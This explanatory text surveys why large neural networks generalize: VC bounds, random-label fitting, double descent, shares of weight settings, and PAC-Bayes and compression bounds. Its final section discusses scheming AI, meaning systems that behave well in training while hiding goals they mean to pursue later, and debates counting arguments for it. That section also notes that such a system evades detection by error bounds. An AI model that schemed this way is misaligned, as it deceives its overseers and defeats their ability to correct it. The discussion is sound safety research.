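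Yet the functions it can return shatter 60,000 points. Take any 60,000 strings, none of which is the complement of another. Each string gets the correct label if we put it in the training set, and the wrong label if we put in its complement instead. The VC dimension is therefore at least as large as the sample, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

We can check a trained network without any of these theorems by measuring its error on images not used in training. MNIST includes 10,000 such test images. After training there is only one function to test, so the bound for finite classes applies with |H| = 1. With 95 percent probability, the true error exceeds the error on the test images by at most 1.2 percentage points, whatever the VC dimension.

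### Ten examples per weight

Baum and Haussler reported that Widrow's rule, which calls for ten training examples per weight to reach 90 percent accuracy, worked fairly well in practice. Later networks were often trained on far fewer examples per weight. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The table shows their results when training used neither weight decay, which penalises large weights, nor randomly cropped copies of the images. Guessing would give a test accuracy of 10 percent.

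| Network | Weights | Weights per example | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 33 | 85.8% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 28 | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 35 | 52.4% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 24 | 50.5% | 99.3% |

The rule of ten training examples per weight would require 16.5 million images for Inception, an image network that applies the same small filters all over the picture. With random crops and weight decay, Inception reached 89 percent accuracy after training on 50,000 images, a 330th of that number. So ten examples per weight may often be enough, but they are not necessary.

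The ratio of weights to examples is also a poor predictor of accuracy. The network with three hidden layers and Inception have nearly the same ratio, and both fit all their training images, but the first classifies 52 percent of new images correctly and Inception classifies 86 percent correctly.

These networks use ReLUs because the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error on a few examples. This requires outputs that change gradually with the weights, whereas a threshold unit's output usually doesn't change at all when a weight changes slightly. The comparison with Widrow's rule is therefore indirect. But ReLUs do not make the theoretical requirement easier to meet, because the largest VC dimension for a given number of weights is higher for ReLU networks than for threshold networks.

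### Networks that fit random labels

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues gave every training image a random label and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The networks still fitted nearly all the training labels, but test accuracy was about 10 percent because the labels had no relation to the images. Training took longer, but only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels.

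On ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 percent of random labels. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it classified 59.8 percent of new images correctly, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, are meant to discourage memorising, but the network still fitted 91.2 percent of the random labels when both were used.

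A VC dimension depends on the most favourable set of points, but these experiments concern the actual training images. A network that fits one random labelling of those images may not fit every labelling, but suppose it can fit at least half. If we merge the ten categories into two groups of five, it can also fit at least half of the two-way labellings of the 50,000 images. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it then shatters some set of at least 25,000 of those images.

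Random labels also limit how informative any theorem of this type can be. If a bound on true error holds for every distribution and uses only the class, the number of examples and the training error, it must hold for random labels. With those labels, the Inception network has a training error of 0 and a true error of 90 percent. The bound must then allow an error of about 90 percent for this network even when the labels are correct and its true error is 14 percent. Better constants can't remove this limit, so a more informative bound has to use something else, such as the learned weights or a prior preference among functions.

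Partly random labels cause a similar problem. If we replace a fifth of the labels with random choices among ten categories, 18 percent of all labels end up wrong. No function can have an error below 18 percent on new data with the same noise, so a network that fits every training label has a gap of at least 18 percentage points between training error and true error. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that this gap remains however much data there is, so no bound on the gap that shrinks to zero can apply to a learner that always fits noisy data perfectly. This is consistent with Vapnik and Chervonenkis, because a class of finite VC dimension eventually fails to fit the noise as the sample grows.

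### Counting only the functions that training finds

The class may be the wrong thing to measure, because a network that can fit random labels may never use that ability on real ones. We could instead consider only the functions that training returns on data from the distribution at hand, and ask for uniform convergence over them, meaning that training error is close to true error for all of them at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) prove in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even this can fail.

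In the simplest example, one linear unit learns labels of +1 and −1. Each input has a signal part, which is a fixed vector for label +1 and the negative of that vector for label −1, and a noise part, which is D independent Gaussian numbers. D is much larger than the number of examples m. Training multiplies each example by its label and adds the result to the weights.

On any example, the signal moves the weighted sum by 4 toward the correct label. On a training example, the noise moves it about 32 further, because the weights contain a copy of that example's own noise. On a new example, the noise nearly cancels. If D is 1,000 times m, the noise's contribution has a standard deviation of about 1, and the unit is wrong on about 4 new examples in 100,000.

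If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signal and label the same, the noise contributes about 32 in the wrong direction. This outweighs the signal, so the unit misclassifies every mirrored example. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the mirrored data set was as likely to occur as the original.

A uniform convergence bound can exclude a fraction δ of all possible data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every function. If δ is at most 1/4, some mirrored pairs of data sets remain in which the unit trained on one misclassifies every example in the other. The unit's error on that other data set is nearly 100 percentage points above its true error, so the bound must be at least that large, even if we keep only functions whose true error is tiny.

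Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden ReLUs. The network had to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples m grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all the moved points wrong, although as a set they have the same distribution as the original data. The network's decision boundary seems to be simple on a large scale but to bend around individual training points.

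Nagarajan and Kolter state two limits of the theorem. It does not rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. It also concerns only bounds that limit the gap between training error and true error in both directions. In the mirrored data, the error on the sample is far above the true error, which would not harm a learner. The argument would not apply to a bound that limited only how far true error can exceed training error, but they know of no easy way to make the existing techniques one-sided.

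### A reply using surrogates

Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence fails when applied directly. Their learner on 40-bit strings shows the same failure, because it gets a whole sample wrong when we train it on the sample's complements. They argue that uniform convergence can still supply most of the argument for generalization if we apply it to a *surrogate*, a modified predictor that stays close to the original.

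Their surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input. Each time it labels a string, it redraws those bits at random and then applies the original learner. On average this leaves the true error unchanged, and the training error rises only very slightly. The original learner is almost always wrong on the complement of a training input. Apart from rare coincidences with other training inputs, the surrogate is wrong there only if the redrawn bits match the discarded ones, which happens with probability 2^(−k).

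Uniform convergence holds for the surrogates, and the theorem transfers the result to the original learner. With 60,000 examples, forgetting 24 of the 40 bits limits the expected error to about 2.4 percent, and forgetting 30 limits it to about 0.03 percent. The bound is no longer vacuous, though it is still far above the true expected error of 1 in 18 million.

They treat linear regression similarly, using a surrogate trained on the same data without the label noise. Alexander Tsigler found an error in the first version of that result. The corrected version needs the same conditions as an earlier theorem by Peter Bartlett and colleagues, so it reinterprets the earlier result more than it extends it.

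The bound's usefulness depends on the choice of surrogate. A surrogate that discards all the data satisfies uniform convergence trivially, but the bound then reduces to the statement that the learner's error equals itself. In both examples, we know exactly which part of the data can be discarded harmlessly. Nobody has identified this part for a trained image network, so the reply shows that uniform convergence can be useful but does not yet explain why such networks work.

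### Test error that falls twice

Textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped function of model size, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) extended this curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit all its training data. Test error often peaks there and then falls again as the model grows, a pattern called double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces the pattern back at least to a 1989 paper by Manfred Opper and colleagues.

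Least squares shows how the peak can arise. Suppose we have 100 examples with p independent Gaussian inputs each, and the value to predict is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. When p is above 100, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and we take the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent finds this solution if it starts from zero. A standard calculation shows that the training noise adds an error on new examples of p/(99 − p) times the noise variance when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) times the noise variance when p is above 101.

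| Number of inputs, p | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added error, as a multiple of the noise variance | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Near p = 100, the weights have barely enough freedom to fit the data, so they have to be very large to match the noise. With 1,000 inputs, small changes to many weights are enough. The total error also includes any part of the true pattern that the solution misses, so it may not fall this far.

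A bound based on the VC dimension of the whole network cannot reproduce the second fall. A wider network can compute everything a narrower one can, because its extra weights can be set to zero, so its VC dimension is at least as large. For a fixed number of examples, the bound can therefore only stay the same or get worse as the network grows.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, give evidence that the peak depends on how we choose among the functions. They trained eight image networks at each of several widths on CIFAR-10. With 20 percent of the labels randomised, the average loss of single networks peaked sharply near the interpolation threshold. They also averaged the predictions of many networks sampled by a noisy form of training. This averaging approximates weighting every network by its plausibility given the data, and the loss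 of the averaged prediction had no clear peak.

The contrast was largest when all labels were random. The best possible prediction then gives each category a probability of 1/10, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.303. Near the threshold, the average of the sampled networks had a loss of 2.303, while single networks had an average loss of 8.659. A loss that high corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 0.02 percent, so the single networks put high probability on wrong labels. Both predictors use networks of the same width, so the size of the class alone cannot explain the difference. Cheng and Spiegel conclude that relying on a single fitted network is a major contributor to the peak, but their theory assumes ideal sampling, which the experiment only approximates.

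Double descent is also less common in practice than people might expect from its fame. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Stopping training early may be one reason. The paper also points out that the double descent curve depends on measuring complexity by the number of parameters, which may be a poor measure for these models.

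### Does classical theory explain it?

*VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent* (2022) argues that VC bounds can predict both falls in test error in simplified networks whose VC dimension can be estimated. It explains each fall separately, because each corresponds to a different way of ordering functions from simple to complex. The VC dimension of the full class never decreases as the network gets wider, so this kind of explanation has to use the VC dimension of some smaller class for the second fall.

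Wilson defends classical theory more broadly but leaves out the VC dimension. In Wilson's view, long-established bounds that give different functions different weights do account for large networks, while those that measure the whole class do not. The puzzle also arises without neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise, and its sign can label any 151 points on a line in every possible way. But if training penalises higher powers more heavily, the polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve. The penalty changes the preference among polynomials without making the class smaller.

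Sterkenburg and colleagues agree that such preferences may exist but doubt that calling them "simplicity" explains the success. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a *class* to good generalisation without assuming that the world is simple. Explanations based on the simplicity of a single function need the further assumption that simple functions suit the data. Which functions count as simple also depends on how we describe them.

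One result from Zhang and colleagues supports this doubt. They fitted all 60,000 MNIST training labels exactly by solving a system of linear equations and got an error of only 1.2 percent on the test images. This method gives the exact fit whose weights have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). After they processed the images with a standard filter, the test error fell to 0.6 percent, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. So a smaller norm does not always mean a better predictor, at least when the representation of the images changes.

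These disagreements are about what explains the success of large networks, and none of the evidence contradicts a VC theorem. Researchers have derived the double-descent curve exactly for simple models, including linear regression. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that a complete theory for deep networks "remains elusive".

### When the inputs change

Even with 261 million examples, Baum and Haussler's guarantee would cover only future inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the 784-100-1 network has a true error of 10 percent, and a new distribution makes no input more than c times as common as before. If the correct labels stay the same, the new error is at most 10c percent. This bound is 20 percent for c = 2 and reaches 100 percent for c = 10, because the new distribution could then consist entirely of images that the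 network gets wrong.

If the new inputs never occurred under the old distribution, there is no such c. MNIST digits are light on a dark background, so a network trained on them has no guarantee for dark digits on a light background, even though the connection is obvious to us.

The change can also be very small. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment with two spheres, every moved point was only 0.1 away from a training point and, on its own, would pass as an ordinary example. The network would have an error of 100 percent on a distribution concentrated on those points, despite its low error on ordinary test data. A larger training sample from the original distribution does not extend the guarantee to such cases.

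### Finding the weights

Baum and Haussler's theorem applies only "if one can find a choice of weights" that fits enough of the training examples. It doesn't guarantee that such weights exist, or that a computer can find them in a reasonable time.

For a single threshold unit, linear programming finds weights that fit all the examples, if any exist, in polynomial time. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given training set is NP-complete for a network with n inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output unit. Even with enough examples, no efficient algorithm can do this for every training set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

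Hardness results of this kind also describe the worst case, so they don't imply that training will fail on a particular data set, just as a missing guarantee doesn't imply a large error. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent fitted even random labels.

The size of those networks probably makes them easier to train. Blum and Rivest had already described a network that is hard to train even though a more powerful one is easy to train on the same examples. For ReLUs, Zhang and colleagues give a construction that fits any labels on n distinct inputs. We choose a direction in which all the inputs have different positions, and place the units' thresholds so that the first input activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on. We then set the output weights in order, using each one to get the corresponding input's label right. Each new weight leaves the earlier answers unchanged.

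With d numbers per input, this takes 2n + d weights. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, that is 102,352 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

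## Weighing functions instead of counting them

The growth function counts every labelling once, however rarely training would produce it. Zhang and colleagues' networks could fit random labels, but when trained on true labels they learned functions that also worked on new images. We can study which functions a network tends to produce by drawing its weights at random and recording how often each function occurs.

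### The share of weight settings

A function's share is the probability that a network computes it when we draw the weights from a fixed distribution. If the weights have finite precision and all settings are equally likely, the share is the fraction of settings that make the network compute the function. Researchers usually draw real-valued weights from a Gaussian distribution.

Take a unit with two binary inputs that outputs 1 when its weighted sum is above 0. It always outputs 0 if both weights are negative, and it computes "or" if both are positive. Each of these two functions has a share of 1/4. If the signs differ, the unit computes one of four other functions, each with a share of 1/8.

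*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that for such units with n inputs, the number of cube corners labelled 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. This holds as long as the weight distribution stays the same when any weight changes sign.

To see why, suppose the sizes of the weights are fixed and a coin toss decides each sign. Let S be the set of positions with negative weights. If we flip a corner's bits at the positions in S, its original weighted sum equals the total size of the weights at the resulting 1s, minus the total size of the weights in S. The number of corners labelled 1 is therefore the number of sets of positions whose total size exceeds that of S. The 2^n sets almost surely have different totals, so each choice of signs gives a different number.

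With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has a share of 1/128. The unit can compute 347,326,352 functions, so this is 2.7 million times the average share.

### From shares to sample sizes

The bound for finite classes divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among all functions. We can instead give each function f a portion δ·p(f), where p(f) is its share. If f has a true error above ε, it fits m examples with probability at most e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ·p(f) and adding up over all functions shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits the data has a true error of at most

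(ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

This is the earlier bound with ln(1/p(f)) in place of ln|H|. It is tighter for functions with a large share p(f) and looser for those with a small one. The shares must not depend on the data.

For a large network, we rarely know what share of weight settings compute the function that training found. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, avoid this problem by studying a learner that draws random weight settings until one fits all the training examples. Their bound requires only p, the share of weight settings that compute the *correct* function.

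Suppose we draw K = ln(2/δ)/p settings before seeing the data. The probability that none of them computes the correct function is at most (1−p)^K, which is at most δ/2. We can then treat the list as a finite class of K functions, for which (ln K + ln(2/δ))/ε examples are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner stops within the list, at a function with error at most ε. Since K is not much larger than 1/p, the number of examples is about ln(1/p)/ε. Buzaglo and colleagues state it as

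m = (ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ)) / ε.

### A small rule in a large network

Suppose the 784-100-1 network stores each number in 8 bits, and the correct labels come from a network with only three hidden units. To reproduce that rule, the larger network needs the right values for the 2,355 numbers that define three hidden units. It also needs the right output threshold and output weights, with the output weights for the 97 surplus units set to zero. The surplus units' own weights can take any values.

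This fixes 2,456 of the 78,601 numbers, so the rule has a share of at least 2^(−19,648). The table shows what happens as the hidden layer grows, for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Examples, from number of settings | Examples, from share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-100-1 | 78,601 | 4.36 million | 136,300 |
| 784-10,000-1 | 7.86 million | 436 million | 685,300 |
| 784-1,000,000-1 | 786 million | 43.6 billion | 55.6 million |

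Each extra hidden unit adds 6,288 bits to the network's description but only 8 bits to those counted for the rule. The guarantee also covers nearly all settings that fit the examples. In the 784-100-1 network, fewer than one in 10^461 of the settings that fit 200,000 examples would typically have an error of 10 percent or more.

In deeper networks, surplus units require more fixed values, because each useful unit needs a zero weight for every surplus unit in the layer before it. Giving each unit a scale factor reduces this number, since a single zero then switches the unit off. For a 784-10-10-1 rule inside a 784-1000-1000-1 network, the number of fixed values falls from 18,861 to 11,952.

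The theorem assumes that a small network labels every input correctly, and nobody knows whether one exists for real images. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate how small it would have to be for their bound to match the error of ResNet-18, an image network with about 30 percent error on ImageNet. With 2-bit weights, it would have an eighth of ResNet-18's channels and about 241,000 parameters.

No one could run this learner on a large data set either. Given our lower bound on the share, the average number of draws for the three-unit rule could be as high as 2^19,648. Experiments with the method have used at most a few dozen training examples.

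### How unequal the shares are

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured each function's share of draws for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs. The network can compute almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. The share of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), so the most common one came up in about 1 percent of draws. The average share is about 3 × 10^(−39). If the pattern continues to the rarest functions, the shares span 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of ten billion draws can show only the first few orders directly.

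The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and measured its Lempel–Ziv complexity, K, which is low when the string mostly repeats earlier pieces. A function's share was at most about 2^(b−aK), where a and b are constants for the network. This is only an upper limit, so a simple function can have a small share.

The formula comes from a general argument about maps that send many inputs to the same output. The argument proves that any strong bias in such a map favours simple outputs, but not that a particular map is biased. According to the London Institute's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026), Thomas Fink has proved that depth itself pushes the output distribution of one exactly solvable layered machine towards exponential decay in complexity.

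A bias towards simple functions may be too weak to help. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If each function's share is proportional to 2^(−K), all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If the shares fall only like 2^(−K/2), a level 20 bits more complex is about 1,000 times more likely, so most of the probability goes to complex functions.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying the strength of the bias in ten-layer networks with smooth tanh units. In these networks, the bias weakens as the initial weights become more spread out. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the levels of complexity were about equally likely. At a standard deviation of 8, each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions together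 had most of the probability.

After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, the more strongly biased network made far fewer errors on the other 64 than the less biased one when the correct function was simple. Both networks did badly when the correct function was very complex. A learner that chose uniformly among all 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

They also capped the complexity of the functions each learner could return. As they raised the cap past the complexity of the correct function, more functions became available. The error of the uniform learner, which treats all functions alike, rose linearly with the cap, as the bound for finite classes suggests, while the strongly biased network's error barely changed.

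Teney (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, finds that a network's architecture biases it towards functions of a particular level of complexity. This level is low with common components such as ReLUs, but it need not be with others.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor favours functions that are simple under *some* way of describing them, so saying that a network favours simple functions can be circular. Lempel–Ziv complexity avoids this circularity because its definition does not refer to the network, but it does not resolve Sterkenburg and colleagues' doubt about whether simple functions suit real data.

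*A brief note on simplicity bias* distinguishes the average complexity of random functions from the complexity of their average. For the unit with no threshold, the average output is 1/2 at every corner except the origin, so the average is very simple even though many of the individual functions are not.

### Does training follow the shares?

Louis (2024) separates the claim that the shares favour simple functions from the claim that gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to their shares. The second could be false even if the first is true, because training follows particular paths through weight space.

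Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the second claim in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They repeated the training a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from different random weights, and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. For comparison, they drew a million labellings from a Gaussian process, which approximates random wide networks that fit the training data.

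There are 2^100 ways to label the test images, and only 166,751 of them have three errors or fewer. Yet a few dozen labellings accounted for 90 percent of the results for both the trained networks and the random ones. Their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 percent for the trained networks and 1.61 percent for the random ones.

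The agreement was similar for other optimisers, convolutional networks and small data sets of clothing images and film reviews. The test could compare only labellings common enough to appear in the samples, so it does not directly measure how often training finds the much rarer, high-error ones. In work the paper cites, Florian Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences when they approximated networks of finite width by another method. The shares seem to explain most of the preference in these experiments, with smaller effects from the optimiser and its settings.

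### Random networks that fit noisy labels

So far, the labels have contained no errors. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) prove results for threshold networks that fit noisy labels perfectly. Each unit in these networks has connection weights of 0 or 1, a whole-number threshold, and a scale factor of −1, 0 or 1. A smaller threshold network provides the correct labels, and noise then flips each label with probability η.

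If the flips are independent of the inputs, a random network that fits all the noisy labels has an expected error approaching

2η(1−η)

on new noisy examples. For η = 0.1, this is 18 percent, while the correct rule has an error of 10 percent. Measured against the *correct* labels, the random network is wrong on 10 percent of new inputs, as often as the noise was wrong in training. The smallest network that fits the data has the same limit.

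If the noise can depend on the inputs, the expected error is at most about 1 − 2^(−h), where h = −η·log₂η − (1−η)·log₂(1−η) is the entropy of the noise. For η = 0.1, this is 28 percent. The bound comes from the number of weights needed to memorise the noise. There are about 2^(hm) ways to flip a fraction η of m labels, and Harel and colleagues construct a network that stores any one of these patterns in about hm binary weights. The exclusive-or of this network and the correct rule fits the noisy data, so the settings that fit the data make up a share of roughly 2^(−hm).

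For a random choice among those settings, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound on the average error:

−ln(1 − error) ≤ (ln(1/share of all fits) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

Putting 2^(−hm) into this formula and letting m grow gives a limit of 1 − 2^(−h), which depends on the number of possible flip patterns but not on the total number of weights.

The theorem's conditions are far from ordinary practice. The networks need at least 16 layers. The number of examples, m, must be much larger than n²·log₂n, where n is the input dimension, but small enough that the same input rarely appears twice. For n = 784, n²·log₂n is 5.9 million. The hidden layers must be wider than about m^(3/4), which is about 120,000 units at 5.9 million examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

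In 2025 Harel and other co-authors extended this work to gradient descent with added random noise, in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics and other Markov Processes*. Their bound on the gap between training error and true error does not depend on the number of weights or the length of training, but it is small only when there is enough noise. The bound also holds for random labels, so any noise level that makes it small must prevent the network from memorising those labels.

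### Bounds based on the learned weights

A guarantee for an ordinary trained network can use the weights that training produced. In 1998 Bartlett proved one that depends on the size of the weights instead of their number. It uses the margin, which is how far a network's output lies on the correct side of the decision level.

For a network of sigmoids with one hidden layer, suppose the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most A. The true error is then at most an estimate based on the training margins, plus about

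A³ · √(ln n / m),

ignoring logarithmic factors in A and m. For 784 inputs and 60,000 examples, the square root is 0.011, so A has to be below about 4.6 for this term to be less than 1. That allows an average weight of only 0.006 on each input of a hidden unit.

In a threshold network, rescaling a hidden unit's weights and threshold does not change the unit's output, so only the output unit has a useful margin. The output unit takes a weighted vote among half-spaces, so a related 1998 theorem by Robert Schapire and colleagues applies. The theorem's bound does not depend on the number of half-spaces, but it includes √(785/60,000), or 0.11, divided by the margin as a fraction of the total voting weight. With a margin of one tenth, this term is above 1 even without the theorem's constants and logarithms.

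Later bounds based on weight norms also do not depend on width. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that, for networks with whole-number weights and inputs, these bounds grow exponentially with depth. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the norms in trained networks grew so quickly as examples were added that several of these bounds got worse.

PAC-Bayes bounds have come closer to measured errors. They apply to a network whose weights we draw at random from a distribution Q. We may use the training data to choose Q but not to choose a second distribution P, the prior. In the formula for random fits, ln(1/share) becomes the relative entropy KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q departs from P. If the network makes training errors, −ln(1 − error) on the left becomes a relative entropy between the training error and the true error.

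In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this to get an informative bound for a network with many more weights than examples. They trained a 784-600-1 network of ReLUs, with about 471,000 weights, to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 using 55,000 MNIST images. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights and adjusted the amount to make the bound as small as possible. The relative entropy was 5,144 nats, or about 0.016 bits per weight. When they trained the network on random labels, the relative entropy was 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous.

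The table compares their result with bounds that Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated from shares, using 10,000 training images. Each task has two categories, so guessing gives an error of about 50 percent.

| Network and data | Bound on error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, noisy network, MNIST | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Valle Pérez and colleagues, convolutional, MNIST | 13.4% | 2.3% |
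| Same network, Fashion-MNIST | 17.5% | 7.1% |
| Same network, CIFAR-10 | 48.5% | 32.0% |

Dziugaite and Roy's figure is a guarantee for the noisy network, not for the original, which had a test error of 1.8 percent. The figures computed from shares depend on two approximations and on the assumption that training chooses almost uniformly among the weight settings that fit the training data. But they follow the measured errors across data sets, which the VC dimension of a fixed network cannot do.

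Training the prior on part of the data makes the bounds much tighter. In 2021 María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues bounded the error of a noisy convolutional network on ten-category MNIST at about 1.5 percent, when its test error was about 1 percent. The final network departs little from the prior, so much of the guarantee comes from something close to an ordinary test on examples the prior was not trained on.

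### Bounds from compression

If a fixed decoding program can reconstruct a trained network from b bits, we can give that network a prior probability of about 2^(−b). This prior contributes a term of b·ln 2 to the bound, however many weights the network has. The method compresses the weights, whereas the sample compression schemes described earlier compress the training examples.

In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this method to obtain error bounds of 11.6 percent on MNIST, 58.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 93.5 percent on ImageNet. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories gives an error of 99.9 percent, so the ImageNet bound rules out very little. Using a prior trained on part of the data lowered that bound to 40.9 percent.

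Lotfi and another group of co-authors later applied the method to a language model the size of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters. They restricted training to changes that a small number of values could describe, then stored those values at low precision. The method guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits, and an ordinarily trained model of this size reaches between 4 and 5. The method also guaranteed that the model's top choice of token would be wrong at most 96.4 percent of the time.

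That calculation counts each document as one example. Follow-up work in 2024 counted each token instead, which gave non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The resulting guarantee is narrower because it applies to new next tokens drawn for the contexts in the training text, averaged over those contexts, and not to new documents.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Marc Finzi and colleagues examined how token-level bounds change with scale. A common rule for dividing computing power between model size and data gives about 20 training tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes 4 bits, describing the model takes 0.2 bits per training token, whatever the model's size. Larger models also have less variable losses and lose less accuracy when compressed, so the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss shrinks as models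 grow.

These methods require a compressed version of the learned network that still works well. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem requires only that *some* small network gives the correct labels, but it applies to networks drawn at random from those that fit the data, rather than to networks produced by ordinary training.

### Counting arguments about deceptive AI

The difference between counting functions and weighing them is also central to a dispute about AI safety. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training to hide other goals it intends to pursue later. A report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a counting argument for expecting schemers. The argument is that many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that doesn't scheme must have benign motives, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

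Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same counting argument would predict that neural networks always overfit, because far more functions fit the training data but fail on new examples than fit both. They argue that, since networks often generalise well, the number of possible outcomes is little evidence of which one training will produce.

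The MNIST experiment supports them on this point. More than half of the possible labellings of the 100 test images contain between 47 and 53 errors, so treating all the functions that fit the training data as equally likely would have predicted about 50 errors. The trained networks made about two on average. Anyone who treats all possible goals as equally likely needs some reason to think the assumption works better for goals.

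Critics answer that we should count weight settings, or descriptions such as computer programs, instead of functions. Simple functions then receive more weight, and the argument no longer predicts overfitting. The measurements of shares support this reply for small networks. They also show that the number of possible schemers doesn't by itself determine their combined share. Suppose there are 2^20 kinds of schemer, and each needs 30 more bits than an honest system. If the shares fall by half for each extra bit, the schemers' combined share is about a thousandth of the honest system's. If each needs only 10 more bits, it is about a thousand times the honest system's. Nobody has measured these quantities for a language model.

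Counting weight settings and counting descriptions could also give different answers, since only a small share of weight settings produce some simple functions. Even a reliable estimate of these shares would not be enough by itself, because the evidence that training follows them comes mainly from small classification tasks, while developers also train language models by rewarding their behaviour.

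People spent years developing methods to prevent overfitting, but these methods only partly explain why networks avoid it. This weakens another objection, that nobody has yet developed such methods for scheming. Zhang and colleagues' networks generalised without weight decay or random crops, and random networks favour simple functions before any training. But people did choose the architectures and initial weights, and the tanh networks with widely spread initial weights generalised badly, so a network that can fit the data will not necessarily generalise well.

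*counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of such arguments: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". For overfitting, the shares are such a reason. For scheming, the reason would have to concern how training forms goals. Low error on new examples is not enough, because a schemer that behaves perfectly throughout training has no training error and could also have no error on new examples from the same distribution. The bounds in this section therefore cannot distinguish it from an honest system.

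A network can learn its training task well and still behave differently under new conditions. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, because the training data fitted both "reach the coin" and "go right". The agent hadn't overfitted in the usual sense, since it played new levels well as long as the coin was in its usual place, and it wasn't scheming, since it wasn't hiding anything.
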